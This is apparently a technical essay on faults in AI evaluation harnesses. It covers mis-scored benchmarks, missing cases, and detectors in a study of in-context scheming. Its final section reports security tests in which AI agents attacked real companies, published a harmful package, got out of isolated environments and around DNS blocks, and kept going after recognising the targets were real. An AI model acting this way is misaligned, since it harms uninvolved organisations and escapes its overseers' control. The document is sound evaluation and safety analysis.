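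Yu and colleagues also looked for projects whose tests were too weak to begin with. In a task from the plotting library seaborn, a function had to handle missing data in x or y, but the only test had values missing from both. They used a language model to write more tests for such cases and reviewed the discrepancies by hand.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 |
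| Tasks with corrected lists | 164 | 271 |
| Wrong patches that had passed, found with the improved parser | 64 | 79 |
| Tasks with tests that were too weak | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong patches that had passed, found with additional tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches in total | 176 | 169 |

If the totals count each patch once, the two methods overlap on 58 patches in Lite but only two in Verified. The additional tests alone would then have missed 77 of the 79 misparsed passes in Verified.

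SWE-bench Verified is the subset of tasks that 93 professional software developers vetted for OpenAI. They judged whether the issue descriptions were clear and the tests appropriate. Neither judgment covered how the parser handled the log, and more than half of the tasks they approved had errors in their test lists.

The corrections affected scores much less than one might expect from the number of corrected lists. The 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard had a total of 3,447 passing patches, so the 64 wrong ones make up 1.9%. Small errors still matter when the leaders are close. On Verified, Amazon's agent led with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo at 54.2%. After both kinds of correction they tied at 53.6%, because seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's were wrong. These figures describe the December 2024 leaderboards.

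The improved parser also relies on text patterns, and the reference patch would pass its lists for the same circular reason. An independent check would have to use another source, such as the total number of tests that Django's test runner prints at the end of the log.

#### Tests that didn't run

Losing a case or its result can also make a good patch count as a failure. In *Beyond Final Code*, Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026) examined eight agents' attempts at the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 1,832 unsuccessful attempts, 56 showed no explicit error that their software could extract, so they read those logs by hand. In 34 of the 56, the tests never ran, because the environment failed to start (18 cases) or an exit command stopped the run (16 cases). In another ten, all the tests passed but the harness reported a failure.

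Not all of these cases are caused by the harness, since a bad patch can stop the tests from running. But on three tasks all eight agents failed for the same reason, which suggested a fault in the benchmark. The harness couldn't set up the tests for one task or collect them for another, and it marked the third as unsolved even though every test had passed. SWE-bench's maintainers confirmed all three bugs and had fixed one by the time Chen and colleagues submitted their paper. Together the bugs could lower an agent's score by at most 0.6 percentage points, and they would not have changed the ranking of these eight agents, since all eight lost the same tasks.

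By 2026 SWE-bench Verified had larger problems that fixing the parser would not solve. OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark has rated it "Flawed" since September 2026.

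### Which outcomes leave the average

Cases can also drop out after the model has answered. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for Inspect, gives an example of a run with four cases. The model gets one right and one wrong. On the third, the scoring code raises an error, and on the fourth, the grading model returns a verdict that the scorer can't read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because it averages only the first two.

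Inspect handles a formatting failure according to which model produced it. If the model under test ignores the requested answer format, the case counts as a zero in the average. If the grading model ignores its format, Inspect removes the case, because the model under test shouldn't lose points for a grading error. This rule is reasonable, but it can remove half of the cases and still leave a score that looks normal.

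Inspect keeps counts of scored and unscored cases next to the score, but the unscored count doesn't include everything that is missing:

| What happened | In the average? | In the unscored count? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered wrongly or in the wrong format | Yes, as 0 | No |
| The scorer marked the reply as empty or a refusal | Yes, as 0 | No |
| The scorer couldn't read the grading model's verdict | No | Yes |
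| The scoring code raised an error | No | No |
| The scorer returned `None` | No | No |

In the example, Inspect therefore reports two scored cases and one unscored case. The third case appears in neither count, and the developer has to find it through the error that Inspect stores with it. If a scorer returns `None`, the case has no score entry, and the developer must already know how many cases there should be to notice that it is missing.

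Inspect stops at the first error by default, so the example can only happen if a developer has changed that setting. Developers have good reason to change it, since otherwise one crashed container could end an overnight run. Another setting makes Inspect score whatever the model had produced before an error interrupted it. With this setting on, if the third case had been interrupted partway and its partial result was wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3 instead of 1/2.

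Repeated attempts can also hide missing verdicts. Inspect can run each case several times, and it combines the attempts into one value before it counts scored and unscored cases. With the default method, a case with one correct attempt and one unreadable verdict gets a score of 1.0 and counts as scored. If this happened to every case, half of the verdicts would be missing but the unscored count would be zero. The individual records remain in the log.

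Developers can also set Inspect to retry a case after an error. A retry may generate and score a new answer, so it doesn't always recover the missing result. For instance, if long answers tend to crash the scorer, retries will gradually replace them with shorter ones.

### How far missing cases could change the result

It is possible to limit the damage without knowing why cases are missing. Suppose the evaluation was meant to cover n cases, the harness scored m of them, and k of those were successes. Each of the n − m missing cases would have been a success or a failure. If all of them were failures, the success rate over the intended cases would be k/n, and if all were successes it would be (k + n − m)/n. So

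k/n ≤ true rate ≤ (k + n − m)/n.

In the Inspect example, n is 4, m is 2 and k is 1, so the range is 0.25 to 0.75. Its width is (n − m)/n, the share of missing cases. If m is zero, the range is 0 to 1, which correctly shows that a vacuous pass gives no information about the score.

This range covers only the uncertainty from missing cases. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out sampling error and any scoring errors in the m verdicts. Calculating it also requires the correct n. A developer who adds Inspect's scored and unscored counts gets 3 instead of 4, and the resulting range of 0.33 to 0.67 is too narrow.

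The bounds are most useful for comparisons. Suppose model A succeeds on 70 of 100 cases, all of them scored, and model B succeeds on 68 of the 90 that the harness managed to score. B's reported rate is 75.6%, which is 5.6 points higher than A's 70%, but its rate over all 100 cases could be anywhere from 68%, two points below A's, to 78%, eight points above.

Sometimes one end of the range is clearly the right answer. The two scores for Gemma-4 on CTI-Bench, 0.2% and 100.0%, are the two bounds. The model itself produced the unreadable replies, so the lower figure is the fairer measure of whether it did the task.

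SWE-bench always reports the lower bound, because it counts every task without a successful test result as unsolved. In the data from Chen and colleagues, 69 of the 4,000 attempts have no test log. In 64 of them the agent had produced no patch, so counting them as failures is correct. For the other five, nobody can tell from the score whether the patch worked.

### Why loss is rarely random

Whether a case goes missing usually depends on the case itself. A time limit removes the slowest runs, and a length limit removes the longest inputs. The bounds would be needlessly pessimistic if cases went missing at random.

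*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) reports such losses in unusual detail. It tests whether language models can detect money laundering in synthetic bank data. The model reads a description of the transactions around one transfer and decides whether that transfer is illicit. If it is, the model also names one of eight patterns, such as a cycle in which the money returns to where it started.

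#### Missing reference labels

One analysis examined how often a model's written reasoning contains the right vocabulary even though its answer is wrong. It searched the reasoning in a sample of 1,000 answers for certain features, pattern names and structural markers. A fully correct answer to an illicit case includes the right pattern, but 240 of the records had no reference pattern for comparison.

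All 240 excluded records were illicit, because benign transfers have no pattern to name. Excluding them removes 34% of the illicit records and none of the benign ones, leaving 456 illicit and 304 benign. The exclusion affects only this check. Checking whether the model correctly called a transfer illicit or benign can still use all 1,000 records.

Of the remaining 760 records, 421 (55.4%) had the right vocabulary and a wrong answer. The published counts also give a range for the full 1,000. Of the 240 excluded records, 123 failed the vocabulary checks, so they can't belong to this group whatever their pattern was. Another 20 certainly belong to it, because the model called an illicit transfer benign. The other 97 depend on the missing labels, so the total for all 1,000 records is between 441 and 538, or 44.1% to 53.8%.

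The 55.4% is above the top of that range. It is correct for the 760 records but wrong for the whole audit, whatever the missing labels turn out to be. The error may be as small as 1.6 points, so the difference between the classes had only a modest effect on this figure. Nitarach and colleagues report the result with both denominators.

#### Requests that the server refused

A second group of cases was lost before the model answered. One of the seven models, Qwen3.5-27B, ran with a limit of 131,072 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) for prompt and answer together. The server rejected any request that could exceed this limit, in one documented case by a single token. In the run analysed most closely, 1,453 of the 3,753 requests with the longer of two prompts came back empty, and 1,443 of those carried this error.

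The scorer kept these cases and treated a missing prediction as "benign", so a refused request counted as a correct answer if the transfer was benign and as a miss if it was illicit. The published breakdown of errors implies that about 900 of the empty results belonged to benign transfers and about 550 to illicit ones. These were 36% of the benign cases and 44% of the illicit ones, so this loss wasn't random either.

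The scorer recorded the model as correct on 1,049 benign transfers in that run. The model had returned nothing for about 900 of these, nearly always because the server had refused the request. The default also lowered the share of illicit transfers the model caught, which averaged 54.5% over five runs, compared with 79% to 98% for the other six models. Nitarach and colleagues give the cause and list missing responses separately in their error analysis. A reader who saw only the detection scores would infer that the model was more cautious.

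#### Transfers missing from their own prompts

The third kind of loss does not change the number of cases. The software built each prompt by starting from the account that had sent the money and collecting the surrounding transactions, following only a limited number of neighbouring accounts. It was not required to include the transfer that the model was supposed to judge, and that transfer was missing from 324 of the 3,753 prompts in the larger test set and 297 of the 2,268 in the smaller one.

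In the smaller set, the omission affected 24% of the illicit transfers but only 8% of the benign ones. Each of these cases still had a prompt and a reference answer, and when the model replied, the scorer received a verdict in the normal form. The bounds don't help here, because m equals n. Even when the transfer was present, the prompt didn't mark it as the one to judge. Nitarach and colleagues found the omissions by matching all 6,021 prompts to the original transaction records, and have since released a version that includes and marks every transfer.

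## The right case read in the wrong place

The money-laundering benchmark counted every case, but some prompts lacked the transfer that the model had to judge. Similar faults can occur at any stage. The harness may receive the right case but read the wrong field, read the right field at the wrong time, use the wrong answer key, run the wrong tests or call the wrong model. Each of these is a *reading error*, a selection error in which the sets I and S contain parts of cases instead of whole cases. If the scorer should read a file as it stands after turn 20 but reads it after turn 1, coverage counted in cases is still 100%, but the later version is in I \ S and the earlier one is in S \ I.

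### Telling a reading error from a scoring error

The scorer's verdict is a function f(x, a), where x is the evidence from the run and a is what the scorer compares it with, such as a reference answer. A developer who knows that the harness judged a case wrongly can find the correct x and a by hand and give them directly to f. If the verdict is now right, the harness gave the scorer the wrong input. If it is still wrong, the scorer's rule is faulty.

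This substitution test has limits. If a harness has both faults, the verdict stays wrong until someone repairs the scorer. A faulty scorer can also be right by luck, so one case is not enough. The result also depends on where the scorer begins, so in the MATH example the developer would have to test the search for the "ANSWER:" line and the comparison separately.

The metric `mean_iou`, from Hugging Face's library of evaluation code, shows how easily the two faults can be confused. It scores image segmentation, in which a model assigns each pixel to a class such as "tumour" or "background". Keras' *Image segmentation metrics* gives the formula for intersection over union (IoU) as

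IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

For the class "tumour", TP counts the tumour pixels the model found, FP the pixels it wrongly called tumour, and FN the tumour pixels it missed. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), so false positives don't affect it.

Zhao and colleagues describe a scoring error in `mean_iou`. They say it computes recall because its denominator omits false positives, and that its scores seemed plausible until a user compared it with a reference implementation. If so, giving it the correct pixels would not fix the error.

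The code in Hugging Face's *mean iou* (2022) counts false positives. It adds the predicted and labelled pixels and subtracts the overlap, which gives TP + FP + FN, the correct denominator for IoU. In the documentation's worked example, one class has 3 true positives, 4 false positives and 1 false negative. The metric correctly reports an IoU of 3/8 and a recall of 3/4, which it labels "accuracy".

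The code can still return recall because, before applying the formula, it drops every pixel whose reference label matches a setting called `ignore_index`. If the only classes are tumour and background, and the user sets `ignore_index` to background, only the tumour pixels remain. Every false positive for tumour is a background pixel, so the code drops them all. Suppose 20 of an image's 100 pixels show a tumour and the model labels all 100 as tumour. The tumour IoU should be 0.2, but with background ignored it is 1.0.

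The same function returns 0.2 when given all 100 pixels, so this is a reading error. The user may have run into it, although Zhao and colleagues don't mention the setting.

They also report a clearer scoring error in the LM Evaluation Harness. A bug in the calculation of ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary, gave Llama-3.1-8B scores near 1.0 on every summarisation task in the LongBench benchmark. A user noticed the bug only by comparing the scores with published ones. Using the correct summaries would not have fixed the scores, because the calculation was wrong.

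### The wrong answer key

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, to test whether models rely on social stereotypes when they answer questions. Some questions give too little context to settle the answer. An item might describe a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi, then ask which of them struggled with the phone. The right choice is the option that means "unknown", and a model that names the grandfather may be relying on a stereotype.

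The scorer has to identify the option that means "unknown", whose position and wording vary between items. In the copy of BBQ distributed by Ai2, a research institute, "Not known" comes third in one item and "Can't be determined" comes first in another.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the BBQ task in the LM Evaluation Harness hard-coded the positions of the "unknown" answers. On a dataset with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without raising an error. They don't give the total number of answers, so the error rate is unclear.

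As a simplified example, suppose each item has three options, "unknown" is equally likely to be in any position, and the code always treats the third option as "unknown". A model that correctly chooses "unknown" every time would score about 33%, while one that always picks the third option without reading it would score 100%.

The scorer's comparison gives the right verdict when it is given the correct position. A scorer control built from the original layout would also pass, because the fixed positions are correct in that layout.

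### The wrong tests

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on competitive programming problems, many of them from the contest site Codeforces. The paper cites the care Codeforces takes with its tests. Expert testers write deliberately wrong solutions to make sure the tests reject them. Users can also submit inputs that break solutions that had passed, and every successful input joins the final test set.

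A developer who examined the benchmark reports that its public test files contain completely different cases, which let some incorrect solutions pass. If that is right, anyone who uses the public files is running tests that the vetting didn't cover. The developer also says the official leaderboard may use the Codeforces tests, in which case its scores would not be affected. This is one person's informal account, and the developer doesn't say how many incorrect solutions pass.

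The fault in LiveCodeBench Pro differs from the one in SWE-bench, where the weak seaborn test was the test the harness was meant to run. LiveCodeBench Pro's description relies on stronger tests, which do exist. Running a suspect solution on the Codeforces tests would show whether the choice of tests had changed its verdict.

### The wrong model

A harness can also send the right question to something other than the system named in the report. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and changed only the company that hosted each model. Every model's scores depended on the host, and the hosts had more trouble with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3.

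Some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies before reaching the length limit, and others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. If a reply is cut off before the answer, the scorer is right to mark the text it received as wrong, but the full reply might have been marked correct.

Other hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived. Epoch AI retried each rejected question up to three times and counted it as a failure if the retries also failed, so an overloaded host made the model look weaker. Epoch AI chose this rule to compare hosts, and it normally resolves such errors before publishing scores on its benchmarking site.

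The interface used to reach a model can also change its score. The developer MiniMax, which has an interest in people using its own programming interface, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, between that interface and the standard one that most hosts support. Even on the evaluator's own computers, the program that runs the model can change the score. Zhao and colleagues cite a report that Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with one such program and 0.070 with another. The two programs split text into tokens and generated answers in incompatible ways, but someone who saw only the lower score could easily conclude that the model knew very little.

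A developer can apply the substitution test here by keeping the questions and scorer fixed and sending the questions to the service run by the model's original developer. Epoch AI says this service can act as a reference, though evaluators with private questions may not want to send them there. Small faults are also hard to detect from a score. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for GPT-OSS, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but that spread could be chance, because a single run of 198 questions with a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points.

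The lost reasoning-effort setting on Amazon Bedrock was easier to detect, because all three effort levels performed the same. A developer who had run only the highest level would have had one plausible score and nothing to compare it with.

Settings can also fail to reach a scorer. COMET, a program that scores machine translations, accepts the value `sparsemax` for one of its settings. Zhao and colleagues report that two of COMET's model types ignore this value and use the default, `softmax`, so the user gets scores computed with a setting they did not choose.

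Some differences of this kind are not errors. Changing the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and prompts, can shift scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Each score is correct for the combination of model and scaffold tested, but it is a mistake to attribute it to the model alone.

### A file read too early

A 2026 study of in-context scheming had two misleading detectors. In-context scheming means that a model secretly pursues a goal it shouldn't have while appearing to comply. The researchers wanted to know whether models do this more when they think nobody is evaluating them. They used a community version of a harness from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In each run, a memo tells the agent that it is either under evaluation or in production, and the agent then has up to 20 turns at a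 command line to complete a task. The main measure was

gap = rate of covert action in production − rate of covert action under evaluation.

The researchers varied the scenario, the goal, the reasoning effort and the visibility of the model's notes, and the gap stayed within a couple of points of zero in almost every case. The largest exception was OpenAI's o1, which had a gap of +0.40 with a goal related to survival. The researchers nearly reran the experiment to confirm that result.

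When they read the transcripts instead, they found that the scenario began with a file, `ranking.json`, that contained only an empty list. On its first turn the agent only read files. The scorer checked `ranking.json` after that turn, found the required items missing and recorded a covert violation before the agent had written anything.

The scorer flagged a run if any turn contained a violation,

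flagged = v₁ or v₂ or … or v_T,

so once v₁ was true, nothing the agent did later could clear it. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 (95%) were false positives. With these corrected, o1's gap fell to 0.00, and the researchers retracted the finding.

Flagging a run for a single bad turn is defensible, since an agent that sabotages a file and later restores it has still sabotaged it. But the scorer's mistakes add up over a run. If it wrongly flags 2% of turns and its errors are independent, it will flag about 33% of honest 20-turn runs.

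By Crayton's formula, the fault would have cancelled out of the gap if it had affected both conditions equally. The scorer flagged essentially every run where the agent read a file before writing one, so it could produce a false gap if o1 read first more often, even by chance, when the memo said "production".

The substitution test suggests a reading error. The rule that a ranking must contain the required items is sensible for a finished file, and a compliant agent's finished file would pass it. A positive control with an incomplete final ranking would have passed despite the reading error. A negative control would have exposed the error only if the planted agent read the file before writing.

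A colleague of the researchers found what they call the same class of fault in a scenario about ranking emails. The scorer gave every model a scheming rate of 1.00 because it counted any change to the order as covert, even when the model made it openly. This is a scoring error by the substitution test, since the scorer would produce the same wrong result with the right emails at the right moment.

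### A detector that counted only covert action

The study's other misleading result came from a scenario in which an agent that defends computer systems learns that it will become an attack agent. The change threatens the agent's goal and would also harm other people, so the agent could be reacting to either. To separate the two motives, the researchers ran four conditions, with a threat to the goal, harm to others, both or neither. In the harm-only condition, the agent keeps its goal but a harmful successor will operate alongside it.

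The standard detector looked for covert action. In the harm-only condition it reported a rate of 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggested that Opus hardly reacts to harm unless its own goal is at stake. The researchers then built a classifier that labeled each run as covert sabotage, open objection (such as a warning in the agent's report) or no response, and applied it to 1,005 runs across all conditions. It found that Opus responded in all 60 of its harm-only runs, openly in 88% and covertly in 12%.

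The table gives the harm-only results for all six models. The detector rates follow from the published response rates and the gaps between the two measures.

| Model | Runs | Covert-action detector | Any response, by classifier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 12% | 100% (94–100) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33 | 0% | 79% (62–89) |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 25% | 87% (73–94) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38 | 60% | 84% (70–93) |
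| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 92% | 92% (74–98) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 100% | 91% (62–98) |

The models' response rates range from 0% to 100% when measured by the detector, but from 79% to 100% when measured by the classifier. The classifier's intervals for the five models other than Opus overlap heavily. Most of the apparent difference in how often the models respond was a difference in how often they respond openly.

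The researchers almost dropped MiniMax-M3 from the study as a model that does nothing. Its detector rates in the four conditions were 8%, 3%, 0% and 0%. The classifier found responses in about 90% of its runs with both threats and 79% of those with harm only, but in only about 5% of those with neither. The 5% rate is a useful negative control because it shows the classifier wasn't finding objections everywhere.

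#### Whether this is a selection error

There is a reasonable case for calling it one. If the evaluation is meant to cover every response to harm, the intended set contains both covert and open responses, but the detector forwards only the covert ones. Opus's open objections are then in I \ S. The symptoms also match, since the harness raises no error, the result looks plausible, and a positive control with planted sabotage passes.

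But the substitution test reveals nothing to correct. Given the complete transcript of an open objection, the detector reports no covert action, which is correct because it was built to detect only covert action. It received all 60 transcripts and applied its definition as intended, and Opus did act covertly in about 12% of the runs. The researchers' error was using the covert-action rate to measure whether the model responded at all.

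This is better described as a failure of construct validity. Fixing the early file read required a change to the code, and a record of which version of the file the scorer had read could have revealed the error. No such record would have revealed the problem with Opus, because the harness did what its definition required. The remedy for that problem is either to report the 12% as covert action or to build a different measure, as the researchers did. Calling every overbroad claim a selection error would make the term useless for finding faults in a harness.

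Whether this counts as a selection error depends on what the evaluation claimed to measure before the run. If the researchers had specified "any response" and then installed a covert-action detector by mistake, the same code and the same 12% would have been a selection error. Their detector came from earlier work on covert scheming, and they kept using it when the question changed.

The study's figures for evaluation awareness need similar care. They count the runs in which a model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under test. This happened in 60–87% of runs with the explicit memo and 0–40% with an ordinary note about checks before launch, though the second range comes from only ten runs per model. Both ranges depend on the memo's content, so neither measures how aware the models are in general. The gap in behaviour stayed at zero even when the explicit memo made the models notice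 the test.

#### How far to trust the study

The study is a forum post and was not peer reviewed. The researchers traced the false positives to specific code and recalculated the results, which is strong evidence that the early file read caused the false positives. The claim that Opus objects openly depends on the classifier.

They validated the classifier on 35 transcripts that they had not used to write its instructions. It agreed with the human labels on all 35, but one person had labelled them, and only nine were open objections. Eleven showed no response, so few that the classifier could still mislabel up to about 28% of such transcripts (the upper end of a 95% interval). Even that error rate would be far too low to make a model that mostly does nothing appear to object openly in 88% of its runs, provided that Opus's transcripts resemble those in the validation set.

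The results for DeepSeek-R1 are much weaker. Its detector rate is higher than its total response rate, which the researchers attribute to the same early-read fault. They also dropped runs that exceeded the time limit, which they say is why the group sizes differ. If they planned 60 runs for each condition, as the largest groups suggest, 49 of DeepSeek-R1's harm-only runs are missing. It responded in 10 of the 11 that remain, so its rate over all 60 could be anywhere from 17% to 98%. The published interval of 62–98% accounts for sampling error in the 11 runs but not for the missing runs.

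## Security tests in which agents reached real organisations

When an evaluation asks an agent to break into a computer, selecting the wrong one can harm people who have nothing to do with the evaluation. This happened several times in 2026. Most of the known cases come from test environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' models before release.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises like the one in Inspect's tutorial, except that the agent played an attacker in an invented story and the hidden string (the flag) was on another machine in a simulated network. The safeguards that normally block misuse were off because the developers wanted to measure what the models could do. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but the connection was open.

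### What Anthropic's review found

Anthropic's statement *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs. Before publishing, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

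The search missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

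Finding the known incidents again is a useful start-to-finish check, but there were only four, all from one company's environments. Detecting all four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40% (the lower end of a 95% interval).

The table compares the incidents. The details of the January case come from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

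| Model | Runs | Access to the intended target | What the agent reached instead | Response to signs that it was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Difficult | A company whose domain matched the fictional target's name | Recognised this in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | No problem reported | A public software registry, and through it a security company | Suspected it, then decided it was in a simulation |
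| Internal research model | 1 | None | One company, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Lost during the run | A third party's machine | Rarely considered that the owner might be unrelated |

Other developers had similar cases. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models, also told that it had no internet access, exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. Semafor reports that Meta was also affected, and TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* describes three intrusions by Google's Gemini. Irregular has published its own account, but The Record notes that it doesn't give the total number of incidents.

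### Three faults in the configuration

The open internet connection is the only fault that all four of Anthropic's incidents share. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it until the July review. Writing "no internet access" in a prompt doesn't close a connection, so somebody has to check that the network matches the prompt. Anthropic says that carefully validating every access path before the tests would have helped.

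The false statement also made the open connection more dangerous. An agent that believes it has no internet access will conclude that every machine it can reach belongs to the exercise. Even a realistic company website won't make it doubt this, since security exercises often include realistic details. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag.

The second fault was the company name. On the simulated network, a name can lead to a simulated machine, but on the public internet it leads to whatever machine the domain's owner has chosen. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the instructions also gave the target's internal addresses, so the agents had a correct identifier. But an address in a prompt is only an instruction that the network has to enforce, and this network let the agents reach other addresses.

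Irregular had checked the name when it built the scenario, but missed the match because the domain was not widely known. A lookup in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, finds obscure domains as easily as famous ones, though the developer would have to try the name with each common ending. Someone could also register a matching domain after the check, so Irregular now proposes to repeat it before each run. A more lasting solution is to use an ending such as `.test`, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register a domain under it, though this makes the scenario somewhat less realistic.

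In the Mythos 5 incident, a document in the simulation referred to a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 registered the name and published a harmful package under it, and 15 real systems ran the package. A check that the name had no existing owner would have passed.

The third fault was that some agents couldn't reach the machine they were supposed to attack. When one of these agents then entered a real company's system, the simulated machine was in I \ S and the company's was in S \ I. In the January run, the agent caused the problem itself by giving the target a duplicate network address. It then tried to quit eight times, but CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that another misconfiguration prevented it.

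If the agent cannot reach its target, the test result is invalid even on a sealed network. The task is impossible, so the harness records a failure regardless of the model's skill. Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and such failures could lead them to choose weaker safeguards.

Irregular traces the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents each had a different fictional scenario. The difference matters for the repair because changing the company's name would have removed the confusion in the Opus 4.7 runs but wouldn't have prevented the Mythos 5 incident. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents.

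### Why a captured flag doesn't show where the agent went

The scorer in a capture-the-flag test can be very simple:

verdict = 1 if the submitted string equals the flag, and 0 otherwise.

The scorer gives a 1 if the agent finds the flag and a 0 if it doesn't, regardless of which machines the agent entered. An agent that spends hundreds of turns in a real company's database without finding the flag gets a 0, as does an agent that gives up immediately. If the first agent then goes back to the simulation and finds the flag, it gets a 1. Both scores are correct under this rule, and a control that tests the scorer with a known flag would pass.

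A correct flag is good evidence that the agent obtained the string the evaluators had hidden, but it doesn't show what else the agent did to get it. In tests by UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside services while looking for a way into the simulated network. If that had worked, the scorer would have correctly accepted the flag.

The harness needs network records to show whose systems an agent entered. Irregular says these records are hard to monitor because ordinary security tools also flag the attacks the agent is supposed to make. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Comparing each destination with a list of intended targets avoids part of this difficulty, because the software doesn't have to judge whether an action looks malicious.

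### Incidents with other causes

#### Internet access by design

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but according to OpenAI's account, the prompt didn't explain how they could use the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

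The network worked as UK AISI had configured it, so the problem differed from the one in Irregular's environments. The agents could contact many machines that they had no permission to attack, and they had only their instructions and judgement to determine which machines they were allowed to attack. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its security tests.

#### Agents that left an isolated environment

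In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models and datasets. They got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A check for outside connections before the run could easily have passed, because the agents created the opening themselves.

#### The tests that reached Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, wanted to see how agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would handle an impossible task. It told them to find the official answers to problems that don't exist in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website on 20 October. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number at 80 and says the agents were free to visit the site to look for answers.

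As in UK AISI's case, the access was deliberate. But Trajectory Labs admits in Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* that it had not asked Epoch AI for permission. The intended set of machines was wrong because it included those of a real organisation that had not agreed to take part. Comparing the selected machines with the intended ones would not have revealed this.

The two organisations then agreed to continue on a local copy of the site, and Trajectory Labs changed the DNS settings so that the site's name led to the copy. On 23 October, some agents realised that they were on a copy and connected to the real site by its numeric address. Like the agents in the Hugging Face incident, they got around a barrier, but this one covered only the site's name. Trying the numeric address beforehand would have exposed the gap. Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses the agents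 had used, but one agent found another. A network that allows connections only to listed addresses doesn't require anyone to predict each route.

From 26 October, Epoch AI knowingly took part in further tests with internet access. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this.

### How much responsibility lies with the agents

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Good evidence supports this. Models from four developers entered real systems while running in the same company's environments, which suggests a common cause. Anthropic's models also had a false description of their situation. Irregular also says that the domain lacked common protections and that most leading models could easily have exploited it.

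The agents reacted very differently, and the configuration doesn't explain why. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The internal research model had the same false information about internet access but stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Google says that Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases. So few runs in such different scenarios aren't enough to rank the models, but they show that an agent could stop.

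Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* emphasises that the model pursued its goal after its own reasoning had identified a problem. By September, Anthropic was also describing the behaviour as misalignment. According to CBS News, the company named "biased reasoning", which favours evidence that justifies the model's actions, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

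In UK AISI's tests, by comparison, the agents had real internet access by design, and Mythos 5 still exceeded its scope in nine runs. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that when Anthropic later investigated, it told the model that it was dealing with real human developers but still found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack. A false statement about internet access therefore can't fully explain this model's behaviour.

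The configuration made the intrusions possible, and the agents' conduct affected how far the intrusions went. Even the research model entered a company's system before it stopped, so better judgement in an agent can't replace closing the connection. The agents' conduct doesn't excuse Anthropic, which trained the models and was responsible for testing them safely.

### Two tests before the run

Let I be the set of addresses that the agent may contact, and R the set of addresses that answer when the harness tries them from the agent's machine. The network is correct if R = I, which requires two things:

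- I ⊆ R, so every intended target answers
- R ⊆ I, so nothing outside the list answers

For the first test, the harness connects to each target with the agent's own network settings. The evaluators can put a random string on the target, separate from the flag, and have the harness read it back, because a reply alone might come from the wrong machine using that address.

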